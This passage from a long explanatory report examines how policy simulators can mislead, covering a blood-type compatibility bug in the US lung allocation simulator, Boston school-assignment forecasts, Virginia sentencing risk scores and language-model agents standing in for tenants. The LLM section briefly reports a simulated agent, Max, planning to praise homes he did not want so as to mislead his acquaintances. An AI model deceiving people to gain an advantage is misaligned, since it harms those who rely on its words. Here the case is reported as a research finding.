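2. **Offers.** When a donor appears, the program scores and ranks the patients on the list.
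3. **Acceptance.** The program works its way down the ranking. For each patient, a regression model gives the probability of acceptance, based on such things as the patient's age and diagnosis, the donor's age and smoking history, and the number of earlier offers. A random draw then settles whether the patient gets the lungs.
4. **Survival.** Another model estimates how long the recipient lives. Patients without a transplant stay on the list, where they may get sicker and die.

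A bank in the earlier simulators could approve more people if it accepted more risk. In lung allocation the number of donors is fixed, so a change in the rules mostly moves transplants from one patient to another.

### A projected gain for type O

Wey, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant*, ran each set of rules ten times. These are the averages for the old rules and for the version that the committee adopted:

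| Blood type | Transplants in two years | Transplants per patient-year of waiting | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 2,304 → 2,586 | 1.54 → 1.85 | 237 → 119 |
| A | 1,954 → 1,724 | 2.05 → 1.38 | 125 → 99 |
| B | 590 → 561 | 1.84 → 1.43 | 47 → 26 |
| AB | 209 → 193 | 2.52 → 1.62 | 26 → 17 |
| All | 5,056 → 5,064 | 1.77 → 1.60 | 435 → 260 |

The overall rate fell even though the number of transplants did not, probably because less urgent patients spent longer on the list. Type O was the only blood type to gain transplants, and it did so in all six versions of the score.

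This projection affected the final rules. The committee had considered giving blood type more weight to protect type O patients, but because the simulations already showed them gaining, it decided that extra weight might disadvantage everyone else (Swanner, 2023, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*). It still added the number of transplants by blood type to its plan for monitoring the new system.

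### What happened after 9 March 2023

The committee received the first monitoring report in July. Transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after it, while transplants for every other blood type had risen. The table compares type O's share of all transplants in the simulator and in reality.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
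| Simulator | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Reality | 45.8% | 35.4% |

The median wait had grown longer for type O patients and shorter for everyone else. Type O patients were also sicker than others by the time they got a transplant, although they had been no sicker when they joined the list.

The old rules generally offered lungs to patients with the donor's blood type before other compatible patients. Under the new score, a very sick type A patient could rank above a less urgent type O patient for a type O lung. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%, and these patients could not make up the loss because they cannot receive lungs from donors with other blood types.

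SRTR staff looked into the mismatch and found that their simulator had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. They had explained this to the committee by 3 August, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2023). Type O patients made up about half of the simulated list, so with no barrier between blood types they got about half of the lungs.

The live system did screen out incompatible patients, so no one received an incompatible lung because of the error. The new rules worked as written, but the committee had chosen the blood type points using a forecast that ignored blood type compatibility.

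### Changing the points

SRTR said that a corrected version of the 2021 simulator would take four weeks from the committee's request. The committee instead used an alternative that a team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had ready, the 2015 version of TSAM with the blood type problem fixed and some other updates.

In the meantime, hospitals could ask a review board to raise an individual patient's score. The board's chair warned that it could not handle requests for every type O patient, and that patients at hospitals that knew about this option would have an unfair advantage.

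The committee's leaders compared 11 ways of awarding the points. They looked for one that gave type O patients more transplants without raising deaths on the list or making surgical teams travel much farther. The winner stretches *p* so that type O gets all five points, and uses a gentler curve:

blood type points = 5 × (25^(*p* ÷ 0.50) − 1) ÷ 24

| Blood type | Points from 9 March 2023 | Points from 27 September 2023 |
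|---|---|---|
| O | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

Type O's lead over type A grew from 0.41 points to 4.70. A straight-line scale would also have given type O five points, but the committee rejected it because it would have raised the median distance between donor and recipient hospitals to an estimated 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the chosen scale and 359 at the time.

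OPTN's board approved the change on 22 September after a two-week public consultation, according to OPTN's formal notice, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). The change took effect five days later, more than six months after the original rules did.

### How many transplants did type O patients lose?

Estimates of the loss vary widely because they compare what happened with different hypothetical scenarios. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that OPTN estimated a loss of roughly 35 transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated that type O patients had probably received 138 fewer transplants because of the error.

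The disagreement arises partly because the total number of transplants was rising. The published percentages imply about 670 transplants in the three months before the change and 780 in the three months after. If type O patients had kept their 45.8% share of the larger total, they would have had about 357 transplants in those first three months instead of 276, a difference of 81.

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate, comparing the original points with the corrected ones. The researchers could not randomise patients, so they designed the study to resemble a trial of the two policies. One group was the 2,803 adults on the list at any time between 10 March and 26 September 2023, and the other was the 2,759 on the list between 27 September 2023 and 14 April 2024. Some patients were in both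 groups. The researchers adjusted for blood type, height, sensitisation and both survival estimates, and also for transplant centre when comparing transplant rates.

Before the correction, type O patients got transplants at 0.40 times the rate of comparable type A patients (95% interval 0.36 to 0.45). Afterwards, their rate was 0.52 times that same baseline rate (0.45 to 0.59), an increase of 29% (13% to 47%). No other blood type's rate changed significantly.

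Lyden and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had been in use from the start. They applied the later transplant rates to the earlier patients, scaling the rates to keep the total number of transplants the same. The table shows the estimated differences, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them.

| Blood type | Transplants | Deaths, or removals because of worsening illness |
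|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 (35.1 to 80.9) | −4.6 (−6.8 to −2.7) |
| A | −48.5 (−72.6 to −25.8) | +4.1 (+2.1 to +6.1) |
| B | −9.5 (−22.0 to +3.9) | +0.7 (−0.3 to +1.6) |
| AB | About the same | About the same |

The total number of deaths is about 105 with or without the error. On this estimate, the error shifted four or five deaths from other patients to type O patients.

Lyden and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and say they cannot separate the effect of the policy from other changes over time, such as a rise in the number of type O donors from February 2024. The results were similar when they used only the first four months of each period, which mostly avoids that rise. The estimated fall in type O patients' risk of dying while waiting, from 3.6% to 3.2%, is indirect evidence, because it comes entirely from the model's higher transplant rate. The researchers found no significant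 change in the death rate among people still waiting. All seven researchers were also affiliated with SRTR, whose simulator had contained the error.

Whether type O patients were worse off than under the old rules is less clear. Lyden and colleagues cite OPTN's one-year monitoring report, in which type O patients' transplant rate fell by about 15% after March 2023, but their death rate on the list fell by about 32%. The new score gave much more priority to the sickest patients, including those with type O. After the correction, type O patients' transplant rate rose by about 20%, which would bring it back to roughly the old level, and their death rate stayed the same. They still had the lowest transplant rate of any blood type.

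The correction also had the side effect of narrowing the gap in transplant rates between tall and short patients. Before the change, patients 175 cm tall got transplants at 1.65 times the rate of patients 160 cm tall, and afterwards at 1.42 times. Lyden and colleagues note that changing one part of a composite score affects the influence of all the others, sometimes in counterintuitive ways.

OPTN's two-year report, from May 2025, found that short-term survival after a transplant was similar before and after the 2023 reform. It also found no clear rise in the number of the sickest patients who died or became too ill for surgery. These results are reassuring about the reform as a whole, but they don't show whether access is fair between blood types.

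The American Society of Transplant Surgeons also complained that OPTN's six-month monitoring report understated the error. According to ArcaMax, a news site, the report emphasised an 11.2% rise in transplants and fewer deaths, and mentioned only later that type O transplants had fallen from 646 to 601. OPTN replied that its monitoring had worked as intended. Pratt reports in *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* that OPTN keeps its root-cause analyses confidential, so modellers elsewhere can't read a full account of why the screening step was missing or why nobody noticed for two years.

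### Limits that would remain without the error

Even with correct code, the simulator would have been unreliable for some questions, because its acceptance model came from offers made in 2018 and 2019, under the old rules. SRTR staff recognised that lungs offered far away in those years were often ones that many nearby hospitals had already refused, so a model that included distance would have learned that surgeons dislike distant lungs. They therefore left distance out, which amounts to assuming that surgeons don't mind it at all.

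That assumption seems to have worked. The simulator projected that the median distance between donor and recipient hospitals would rise from 195 to 353 nautical miles, and the real figure rose from 193 to 359. Some of this accuracy may be due to luck, since the missing blood type screen also affected where lungs went. The simulator's distance projections were within 2% of the real figures, but it overstated type O's share of transplants by almost 16 percentage points.

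Assumptions about behaviour can make a simulation misleading even when nobody has found a coding error. *Increasing Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black and Asian Patients* (Nayebpour, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) simulated a US policy that lets some patients with blood type B receive kidneys from donors with a subtype of type A. The policy matters for racial equality because Black and Asian patients are more likely than others to have type B. Under the existing rules, such transplants made up 4.5% of the simulated total but 2.6% of the real total in 2021. The simulator assumed that every hospital would perform them, but many don't.

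The simulator's patient data were also out of date. The software could use only the 2010 waiting list, on which 18% of patients were over 65, compared with 25% in 2021. The MIT team's lung simulator also relied on older patient data and an older acceptance model. The lung committee therefore checked its results against a simpler method. SRTR reordered the real offer lists from March to July 2023 using the proposed points, and assumed that each lung would go to the patient now in the position at which it had been accepted. This method uses recent data but cannot show how hospitals would respond to a new order. The new points did better under both methods, and because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than a second run of either one would be.

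Simulators also have to estimate some outcomes. If a patient got a transplant in reality but not in the simulation, no record shows how long that person would have lived without it. One solution is to find a similar patient who never got a transplant and use that patient's outcome. As with predictions about refused loan applicants, this can mislead if the original decisions depended on something not in the data.

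Valapour and colleagues warned in 2022 that simulations simplify reality and are valid only for comparison with other simulations. Here even the comparison was wrong about the direction of the change for type O. The missing screen barely affected the result for the old rules but badly distorted the result for the new ones, so the error did not cancel out, as the usual argument for such comparisons assumes. Repeating the runs did not reveal the error, because type O's share stayed between 50.8% and 51.3% in all ten.

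### Would matching past totals have exposed the error?

Comparing the faulty program's simulation of the old rules with real transplants would almost certainly not have exposed the error, even if the comparison was by blood type. In that simulation, type O patients got 45.6% of transplants, close to their real share of 45.0% in 2017 to 2019 and 45.8% just before the change. This is probably because the old rules sorted patients by blood type before ranking them, so most lungs would have gone to a compatible recipient before the program reached anyone incompatible. The new score does not sort by blood type, so only the missing compatibility screen could have kept incompatible patients out.

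Testing the simulator on an earlier reform would probably have missed the error too. Valapour and colleagues cite a 2020 study that checked TSAM's predictions about a reform that shared lungs over a wider area. But that reform kept the sorting by blood type, and SRTR rebuilt TSAM afterwards for the 2023 reform.

Newer simulators still rely heavily on past totals. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, present MoLAPS, a lung model built from the records of 10,279 adult patients and 8,289 donors from 2017 to 2019. So far it simulates the rules from before 2023, although its designers built it in modules so that users can replace them. These are some of its results:

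| 2017 to 2019 | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 7,352 | 7,345 |
| Unused organs | 622 | 621 |
| Deaths on the waiting list | 516 | 507 |
| Type O share of transplants | 45.0% | 44.1% |

The match is very close, but some of it is automatic. The researchers tuned the model to reproduce the number of unused organs, among other things. Because the donors are fixed and all the other organs are transplanted, the match on transplants adds almost no evidence.

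The simulated patients match the real ones less well than Shin and colleagues report. They find no significant difference by age, ethnicity, diagnosis or blood type, but their published *p*-values are what the test gives when applied to percentages, as if there had been 100 transplants instead of 7,352. The gap between the simulated and real shares of patients aged 65 to 74, 30% and 33%, could easily arise by chance among 100 transplants, but not among 7,352. Repeating the test on the actual counts gives significant differences by age, ethnicity and diagnosis, but not by blood type.

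The ethnic differences matter most for a study of fairness. MoLAPS simulates 805 transplants and 62 waiting-list deaths among Black patients, compared with 702 transplants and 75 deaths in reality. Anyone using it to study racial gaps would start from a simulation in which Black patients do better than they really did.

The model was also much less accurate outside the years used to tune it. For 2016, it simulated 276 deaths on the waiting list, but the real number was 163. Shin and colleagues present this as a check on robustness rather than a fair test, since they ran the model with later geographic rules that did not apply in 2016. It still suggests how large the errors can become when the simulated rules differ from the real ones.

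Kakavand, Coemans and colleagues (2026), in *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany*, simulated kidney allocation from 2006 to 2017. Their median run produced 19,517 transplants, exactly the number in the national registry. This match is also weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the number of donated kidneys was an input and thousands of people were always waiting. Figures that were not inputs are more informative. The model had 3.5% too few deaths and other removals from the list, and its median time from starting dialysis to transplant was 6.95 years, compared with 5.81 in the registry.

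They then used the model to test removing a programme that reserves most kidneys from older donors for patients aged 65 or over. Waits for younger adults improved relative to those for other patients, while older patients found it harder to get a transplant. The model overstates waits by more than a year, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size.

Verification would have guarded against the lung error better than any comparison with the past. Both new projects describe suitable checks. Shin and colleagues followed individual patients through the program and tested donor-recipient matching separately. Kakavand and colleagues tried extreme inputs and rewrote critical parts of the code to check that the versions agreed, although they did this mainly for the part that removes patients from the list. They also published their code, so outsiders can look for mistakes. By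 contrast, Shin and colleagues describe the public version of TSAM as a black box.

The simplest check would have been a table of donors' blood types against recipients'. Every incompatible pair should have a count of zero, but many would have had higher counts in the 2021 runs. SRTR's published results by blood type counted only recipients, but the problem could have been suspected even from those. Type O patients got 51.1% of simulated transplants, while only about 50% of donors had type O. Even if every type O lung had gone to a type O patient, the real share could hardly have exceeded 50%, and the new rules had just ended type O patients' general priority for those lungs.

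Such a table in the German paper helps show where its model differs from the registry. In the registry, 37.6% of donors and 36.1% of recipients in the main kidney programme had type O blood, so some type O kidneys must have gone to patients with other blood types. In the model, both figures are 39.1%, and the donor and recipient shares also match for every other blood type. The simulated programme therefore seems to give each kidney only to someone with the donor's own blood type, which would make type O patients look slightly better off than they were.

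## Forecasts compared with what happened: Boston schools and Virginia courts

The error in the lung simulation was discovered because patients lost transplants. Forecasts checked only after something goes wrong are a poor guide to how well simulators usually do. For a fairer test, Pathak and Shi published predictions about a new school assignment plan in Boston before the deadline for families to apply under it, in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014). They later compared those predictions with what happened, in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2018). To their knowledge, nobody had done this with a model of this type since a 1970s study of San Francisco's BART railway.

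### How Boston assigns children to schools

Until 2013, Boston was divided into three zones, and a family could rank any elementary school in its zone or within a mile of home, plus a few others. The new plan gave each address its own list, made up of every school within a mile and the nearest few in the better "tiers", which the district based on test scores. For an average applicant to Kindergarten 1 (K1), the year before compulsory schooling, the change removed 16 schools from the list, added two or three and kept nine.

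A computer then assigns the places. Each child applies to the family's first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to their next choice, where they may displace a child with lower priority, and this continues until every child has a place or has run out of choices. Children already at the school have the highest priority, followed by younger siblings of pupils, and a lottery number breaks ties.

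People wrote the priorities and the lists that this rule uses, and the computer only carries them out, so the rule was not machine-learned. The test is still informative about learned policies, because both these forecasts and simulators of learned policies need a model of how people behave that is fitted to data from the old rule and used to predict results under a new one.

### A model of what families want

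Pathak and Shi fitted a multinomial logit, a standard model of choice. It gives each school a value for each family:

value = school's general appeal + Σ (weight × feature) + a random personal taste

The features include distance, whether the child already attends the school, whether a sibling does, and whether the programme suits a child who is learning English. In a simple version fitted to 2012 data, each extra mile subtracts 0.395 and a sibling at the school adds 2.143, so a sibling is worth about 5.4 miles of travel. If two schools have values *a* and *b* before the random part, the family prefers the first with probability

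e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*)

If two schools are identical except that one is a mile further away, the family picks the nearer one 60% of the time. If one is instead three miles further away but a sibling goes there, the family picks the further one 72% of the time.

The version used for the forecasts also let the weights vary with race and neighbourhood income. Black and Hispanic families, for example, seemed willing to travel further. A more flexible version, in which each family had its own weights, gave almost identical forecasts.

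The competing forecast used a rule that did not have to be fitted to data. It assumed that families rank the child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then (for English learners) a school with a suitable programme, then schools in a better tier, then schools a shorter walk away. Consultants to the district had used a similar rule.

Each simulation drew a pool of applicants, using the previous year's as stand-ins and recent trends for the numbers. It then drew every family's top ten choices, gave out lottery numbers and ran the assignment. After 1,000 simulations, Pathak and Shi had forecasts of three things for each of 14 neighbourhoods:

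- **Access:** the average chance that a child would get into a school in the top two tiers if the family ranked all such schools first.
- **Distance:** the average walking distance to the assigned school.
- **Unassigned children:** the number without a place after the first round.

### The scores

The table shows the typical error per neighbourhood for K1 and Kindergarten 2 (K2), the first compulsory year. The last two columns show the error when the forecast uses the families who actually applied in 2014 instead of predicted applicants, but still predicts their choices from older data.

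| | Simple rule | Choice model | Simple rule, real applicants | Choice model, real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 access (points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| K1 distance (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| K1 unassigned children | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| K2 access (points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| K2 distance (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| K2 unassigned children | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

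The choice model was clearly more accurate than the simple rule for K1, but no better for K2. In an earlier trial on 2013 data, however, its error for K2 access had been only 5 points, compared with 31 for the simple rule.

The simulator was also far too confident. Judging by the spread of its own runs, it should have been off by about 7 unassigned K2 children per neighbourhood, not 41. The result fell inside the 95% range in only two neighbourhoods out of 14. The forecasts had put the number of unassigned K2 children below 11 everywhere except East Boston, so errors this large must mostly be underestimates. (These are not counts of children who ended up without a school. Pathak and Shi ran the real rankings and lottery numbers with the previous year's number of seats, while the district adjusts seats as it goes and must find every K2 child a place.)

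With the real applicants, the choice model's errors for unassigned K2 children and for K1 access each fell by two-thirds. The simple rule's error for K2 access rose from 13 to 22 points, so its earlier good score had come from two mistakes cancelling out.

Families' preferences had changed little. When Pathak and Shi refitted the choice model to the 2014 rankings, its forecasts of access, distance and unassigned children hardly improved. They conclude that the main problem was predicting who would apply. For K2 access, though, using the real applicant data removed only 3 of the 15 points of error. The assumption that every family ranks ten schools caused more of the error, since using the real list lengths cut the refitted model's error from 13 points to 7.

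### Who the forecast got wrong

The forecast of applicants was good on race and neighbourhood. Each racial group's share of the pool was within 1.5 percentage points of the forecast, and each neighbourhood's share was within about half a point. The large errors were elsewhere:

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| K2 applicants already in the school system | 1,482 | 2,051 |
| New K2 applicants | 2,196 | 1,875 |
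| New K1 applicants | 2,652 | 2,313 |
| English learners, share of K2 applicants | 30.8% | 14.6% |

Pathak and Shi say they made the first error because they misunderstood how the district codes continuing pupils, and they think they might have foreseen it. They could not tell whether there were fewer new applicants than forecast because Boston had fewer young children or because more families chose charter, private or suburban schools. If the new plan discouraged some families from applying, then applicants withdrew in Boston as they do in the Eutopia simulator.

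The number of English learners fell mostly because a different office of the school district had changed the test that decides which children qualify, not because the families had changed. The enrolment staff working with Pathak and Shi did not know the effect this would have. Anyone who had used the simulator to check how English learners would fare would have been studying a simulated group twice the size of the real one.

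Forecast errors differed by neighbourhood, but the published figures showing this come from the 2013 rehearsal. The choice model predicted that K2 children in Charlestown would travel 1.77 miles, but they travelled 0.98. In East Boston it predicted 2.30 miles, and they travelled 1.82. Bridges separate both places from the rest of the city, and the model overestimated families' willingness to cross them. Half of Charlestown's applicants were white and three-quarters of East Boston's were Hispanic, so this error was related more to geography than to race. Pathak and Shi did not evaluate the forecasts of access or distance by race, so it is unknown whether the model was equally accurate for Black and white families.

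### Would Boston have picked another plan?

Boston used an earlier set of these forecasts to choose among several plans, so the ranking of the plans mattered more than any single number. Pathak and Shi therefore checked how often the forecasts put two plans in the wrong order. In Allston-Brighton, for example, forecast access for K1 children was 96% under the plan Boston chose and 95% under a six-zone plan. When recalculated with the real applicants and a model of their real choices, the figures are 78% and 87%, which reverses the order.

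Across all neighbourhoods, both grades and all three measures, the choice model reversed 16% of such comparisons and the simple rule reversed 32%, while a coin toss would reverse half. Given the actual applicants, the choice model would have reversed only 5%. Pathak and Shi think that Boston might have chosen differently with a better forecast of who would apply, but that the model was still much more useful than the simple rule. Their benchmark is partly simulated, because Boston never tried the other plans, and it assumes that the same families would have applied under every plan.

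The test covers only the first year, when the reform had hardly begun to change schools' test scores and racial mix. Families' choices depend partly on both, so a forecast for year ten would also have had to predict how the scores and racial mix would change.

### A risk score that judges could ignore

People applied the rule in Virginia's courts and could choose not to follow it, whereas a computer applied Boston's rule exactly as written. Virginia wanted to keep the least risky quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail. Its sentencing commission analysed 1,500 past cases for factors that predicted a new felony conviction within three years, and turned the results into points. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult adds 9. Being unmarried or unemployed can also add points.

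From July 2002, courts across the state used this score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who faced jail or prison and had no violent convictions. If the score was below a cut-off, the form recommended "diversion", meaning probation or a shorter jail term instead of prison. The score does not use race, but among people facing the same recommended sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to fall below the cut-off. Defendants aged 23 or over were 15 points more likely than younger ones to fall below it.

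Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the score's effects by comparing how sentences changed for eligible and ineligible offenders. Judges took the score into account. People who narrowly missed a recommendation for diversion were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people who narrowly got one. But judges diverted only 44% of those with a recommendation, and the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges seem to have become more lenient towards people with low scores and less lenient towards everyone else. There was no reliable evidence that reoffending fell.

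### If judges had obeyed

Nobody published a forecast for Virginia beforehand. Stevenson and Doleac instead simulated obedience afterwards. Everyone below the cut-off avoided jail and prison, and everyone above it got the sentence that a model predicted from the score and the sentencing guidelines alone, so two people with the same score and guideline sentence were treated alike. These are the simulated and real changes, for young defendants relative to older ones and for Black defendants relative to white ones:

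| | Judges obey (simulated) | All judges (real) | Half of judges who responded most (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23: chance of jail or prison | +15 points | +4 points | Similar to all judges |
| Under 23: length of sentence | About +50% | About +12% | Similar to all judges |
| Black: chance of jail or prison | +3.7 points | No clear change | About +4 points |
| Black: length of sentence | About +8%, not significant | No clear change | About +17% |

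There is solid evidence that judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and guideline sentence. Courts have long shown young defendants more mercy, but being young raises a defendant's risk score. A simulation based on the score alone would have overstated the harm to young people almost fourfold.

The results for race are less certain. The simulated increase for Black defendants shrinks and is no longer statistically significant if diversion means a short jail term for people who were facing prison. The real data don't rule out a statewide increase of up to about 12% in sentence length. But among the judges who responded most to the score, the gap between Black and white defendants grew at least as much as in the simulation, even though these judges did not follow every recommendation. This was partly because judges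 were more likely to spare white defendants with high scores than Black defendants with the same scores. Following only some of the recommendations therefore doesn't simply weaken the simulated effect.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add in the published version of the paper that incarceration would have fallen, as originally intended, if judges had strictly followed the risk score. That projection assumes other officials would not have changed their behavior in response. Most felony cases end in a guilty plea, and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate. If judges had to follow the score, prosecutors might charge people differently or offer different deals.

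A second Virginia score, for sex offenders, led to more lenient sentences even though it could only raise the top of the recommended range. After its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac's best guess, which several judges suggested to them, is that a low score gives a judge political cover for a lenient sentence. A simulator based only on the rule as written probably could not have predicted this.

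### Modelling the people who apply the rule

The two cases call for different fixes. Boston's simulator modeled families' preferences well but used the wrong pool of applicants, so its users could have tested it on several plausible pools, as Pathak and Shi now recommend. Testing on different defendants would not have fixed a simulation of Virginia's courts that assumed judges would follow the policy, because it would still have lacked a model of how judges behave.

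Such a model can reverse a conclusion about which group does better. Suppose a score recommends diversion for 20 of 100 young offenders and 35 of 100 older ones. If judges follow it exactly, the diversion rate is 15 percentage points lower for young offenders. Suppose instead that judges divert 43% of older offenders who have a recommendation and 15% of those who don't, and that both rates are 7 points higher for young offenders. These rates are invented but close to Virginia's. The judges then divert 28 of the young offenders and 25 of the older ones. Whether the score has helped or harmed young offenders still depends on how lenient judges were before they had it.

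Most of the lending simulators described earlier apply the policy exactly. That is reasonable for an automated cut-off, but not for a bank whose loan officers can override the model. The lung simulator, by contrast, included surgeons' decisions to accept or refuse an organ. Simulating only how decision-makers respond on average may not be enough, either. Albright (2023) found that some decision-makers followed algorithmic bail recommendations more than others, and that this contributed to a racial gap like the one in Kentucky.

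Nobody can observe how officials respond to a score before they have one, but a pilot can supply some evidence. Virginia tried an earlier version in six court circuits before 2002, and Stevenson and Doleac found broadly similar effects there, so a careful study of the pilot would probably have shown the state that incarceration might not fall. Even that evidence would have become outdated, because judges appeared to use the score less over the years.

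## Populations played by language models

A city rewriting its public housing rules may, unlike Virginia, have no pilot to learn from and no records of how tenants would react. Some researchers now fill this gap by using a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to simulate the tenants.

### One household looks for a flat

Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SRAP-Agent*, simulate 51 households competing for 28 public rental homes. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 plays each household from a written profile. One of them is John, who is 50 and married with one child. He can pay up to 2,500 yuan and likes modern, high-tech flats. His search goes like this:

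1. The allocation policy puts John in a queue, for example by budget or family size.
2. While he waits, he reads posts on a forum and exchanges messages with acquaintances. The language model sorts what he hears into trusted and suspicious information.
3. When his turn comes, the program sends the model his profile, his memories and the homes still available in his queue. The model picks a community, then a type of home, then a particular home, or gives up. In some versions of the policy, John can decline and try again a limited number of times.
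4. If he takes a home, the program reveals details that a viewing would show, and John may post about them. The next household chooses from what is left.

At one point John has four homes to choose from and two more chances. He considers all four good choices when GPT-3.5 plays him, but when the stronger GPT-4 does, he notices that none seems to have a separate kitchen and leans towards waiting.

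In SRAP-Agent, how much a kitchen matters to John depends on the language model, the wording of the prompt and chance, rather than on a set number. With written rules, as in Eutopia or the Boston forecasts, this step would be a formula, and a critic could dispute its numbers or try others. SRAP-Agent's queueing rules are still ordinary code.

Agents played by language models can do things that nobody programmed. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, point out that if-then rules keep a simulation transparent but cannot capture conversation or respond to unforeseen events. In SRAP-Agent, an agent called Max planned to praise communities he did not want so that his acquaintances would look there. The program partly prompted this plan by having each agent decide whether to tell the truth and giving it the goal of getting the home it wants.

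### What the housing simulation measured

Ji and colleagues measured total satisfaction, waiting times and several kinds of inequality. They also used a search algorithm to look for better policies and compared the results with simplified versions of three cities' rules. "Reversed pairs" are pairs of households in which the larger family got the smaller home.

| Policy | Total satisfaction | Average wait (rounds) | Reversed pairs |
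|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 420 | 1.9 | 223 |
| Beijing | 409 | 1.6 | 415 |
| Hong Kong | 392 | 3.5 | 275 |
| Optimised for satisfaction | 428 | 1.9 | 222 |
| Optimised for fairness | 425 | 1.9 | 194 |

The optimised policies barely beat the Singapore rules. Satisfaction rises by 7.5 points, with a published margin of 12.7, and reversed pairs fall by 29.5, with a margin of 32.5. The policies' scores also depend on the simulator that produced them, as do those of the lending policies trained by trial and error.

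The test most relevant to a fairness audit gave priority to the fifth of households with the lowest budget per person. Compared with first come, first served, this improved their satisfaction relative to other households' in six of eight comparisons, though one of those improvements was close to zero. In the other two, their relative satisfaction fell, and one of those falls was the largest change in any of the eight. The satisfaction measure comes partly from a language model, since it includes scores that the simulated tenants give the homes.

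Ji and colleagues also report a Gini coefficient for housing space that seems too low for the number of homes: 0.37 under their fairest policy. The coefficient runs from 0 for perfect equality towards 1. If 28 homes go to 51 households, at least 23 households get nothing, so the coefficient can't be lower than 23/51, or about 0.45. Either the calculation left out some households without a home, or the simulation had more homes than the paper states.

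Some results depend more on software design than on housing policy. When the researchers removed the agents' memory, the number of reversed pairs rose from 194 to 342, a change far larger than the difference between the Singapore rules and the fairest policy. Removing the forum and the private messages changed almost nothing, although realistic social behaviour was a main reason for using language models.

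Ji and colleagues did not check any simulated outcome against real tenants. They took the distributions of rents and home sizes from public statistics, and a language model made up the households' tastes. They also asked people to compare the agents' answers with human answers. The judges found GPT-3.5's answer more rational in 30% of cases, the human's in 27%, and both rational in 36%. GPT-4's answer was judged more rational 49% of the time, so the researchers chose GPT-3.5 as the more humanlike model. This test can show that the reasons given by John, a simulated tenant, sound sensible, but not that a real 50-year-old with his budget would take the flat.

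### Later simulations, and checks against real people

Later projects have extended the approach to other policies. *LLM Economist* (2025) has a language model design taxes for 100 simulated workers, whose skills follow the distribution in US census survey data. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) simulates energy subsidies in a Budapest neighbourhood and reports how unequally the burden of energy costs falls on households. It checks its simulated electricity use against real meter readings, but these come from another region and an earlier period.

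*Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated tenants with 1,068 real Dutch tenants, who answered a survey about energy-saving renovations on a five-point scale. The best model matched 37% of the answers exactly, with an average error of 0.87 points. That is hardly better than always answering "neutral", which would match 36% with an average error of 0.91 points, judging by the published shares of each answer. The tenants most alarmed about costs, who are very likely to reject a renovation, were among the hardest to predict. The language models tested were small or old, so newer ones may do better.

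A language model can also get an average right for the wrong reasons. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a US survey experiment with 843 people. When a proposed affordable-housing project moved from two miles away to an eighth of a mile, homeowners' support fell 0.285 points more than renters' on a four-point scale. One model came close, at 0.242, but it understated the difference among Republicans and overstated it among independents. Changing the order of the questions shifted its result by 0.367, more than the whole effect. Its answers also varied too little within groups, typically with about a tenth of the human variance.

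Too little variety among simulated people can seriously distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a flat costs 1,200 yuan, and people in a poorer group will pay at most 1,000 on average, while those in a richer group will pay at most 1,400. If the standard deviation is 300 in both groups, 25% of the poorer group and 75% of the richer group would take the flat. If the simulator produces only a tenth of the variance, the shares become 2% and 98%. The gap grows from 50 percentage points to 96, even though the simulator has both averages right.

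Language models sometimes reproduce patterns across groups. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that six models greatly understated how much life satisfaction varies among people with similar incomes, but all six correctly showed more variation among poorer people.

Interaction between agents adds another source of error. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) asked language models which way the results of 30 classic social experiments went, then had the models play the participants. The best model scored 0.847 at predicting the direction of the effects but only 0.453 when its agents had to reproduce them. One explanation is that a model can interpret a situation as people do and still act differently. For example, if people cooperate only when they expect to benefit, a policy that makes cooperation beneficial more often will increase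 cooperation, but a simulation whose agents always cooperate will show no effect.

Hoshino and colleagues found that, in matching systems like the one that assigns Boston's school places, language-model agents reported their true preferences much more often than human subjects did in comparable experiments. A simulator built from such agents would therefore miss any disadvantage to families who misunderstand the system and rank schools badly.

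### When every simulator makes the same mistake

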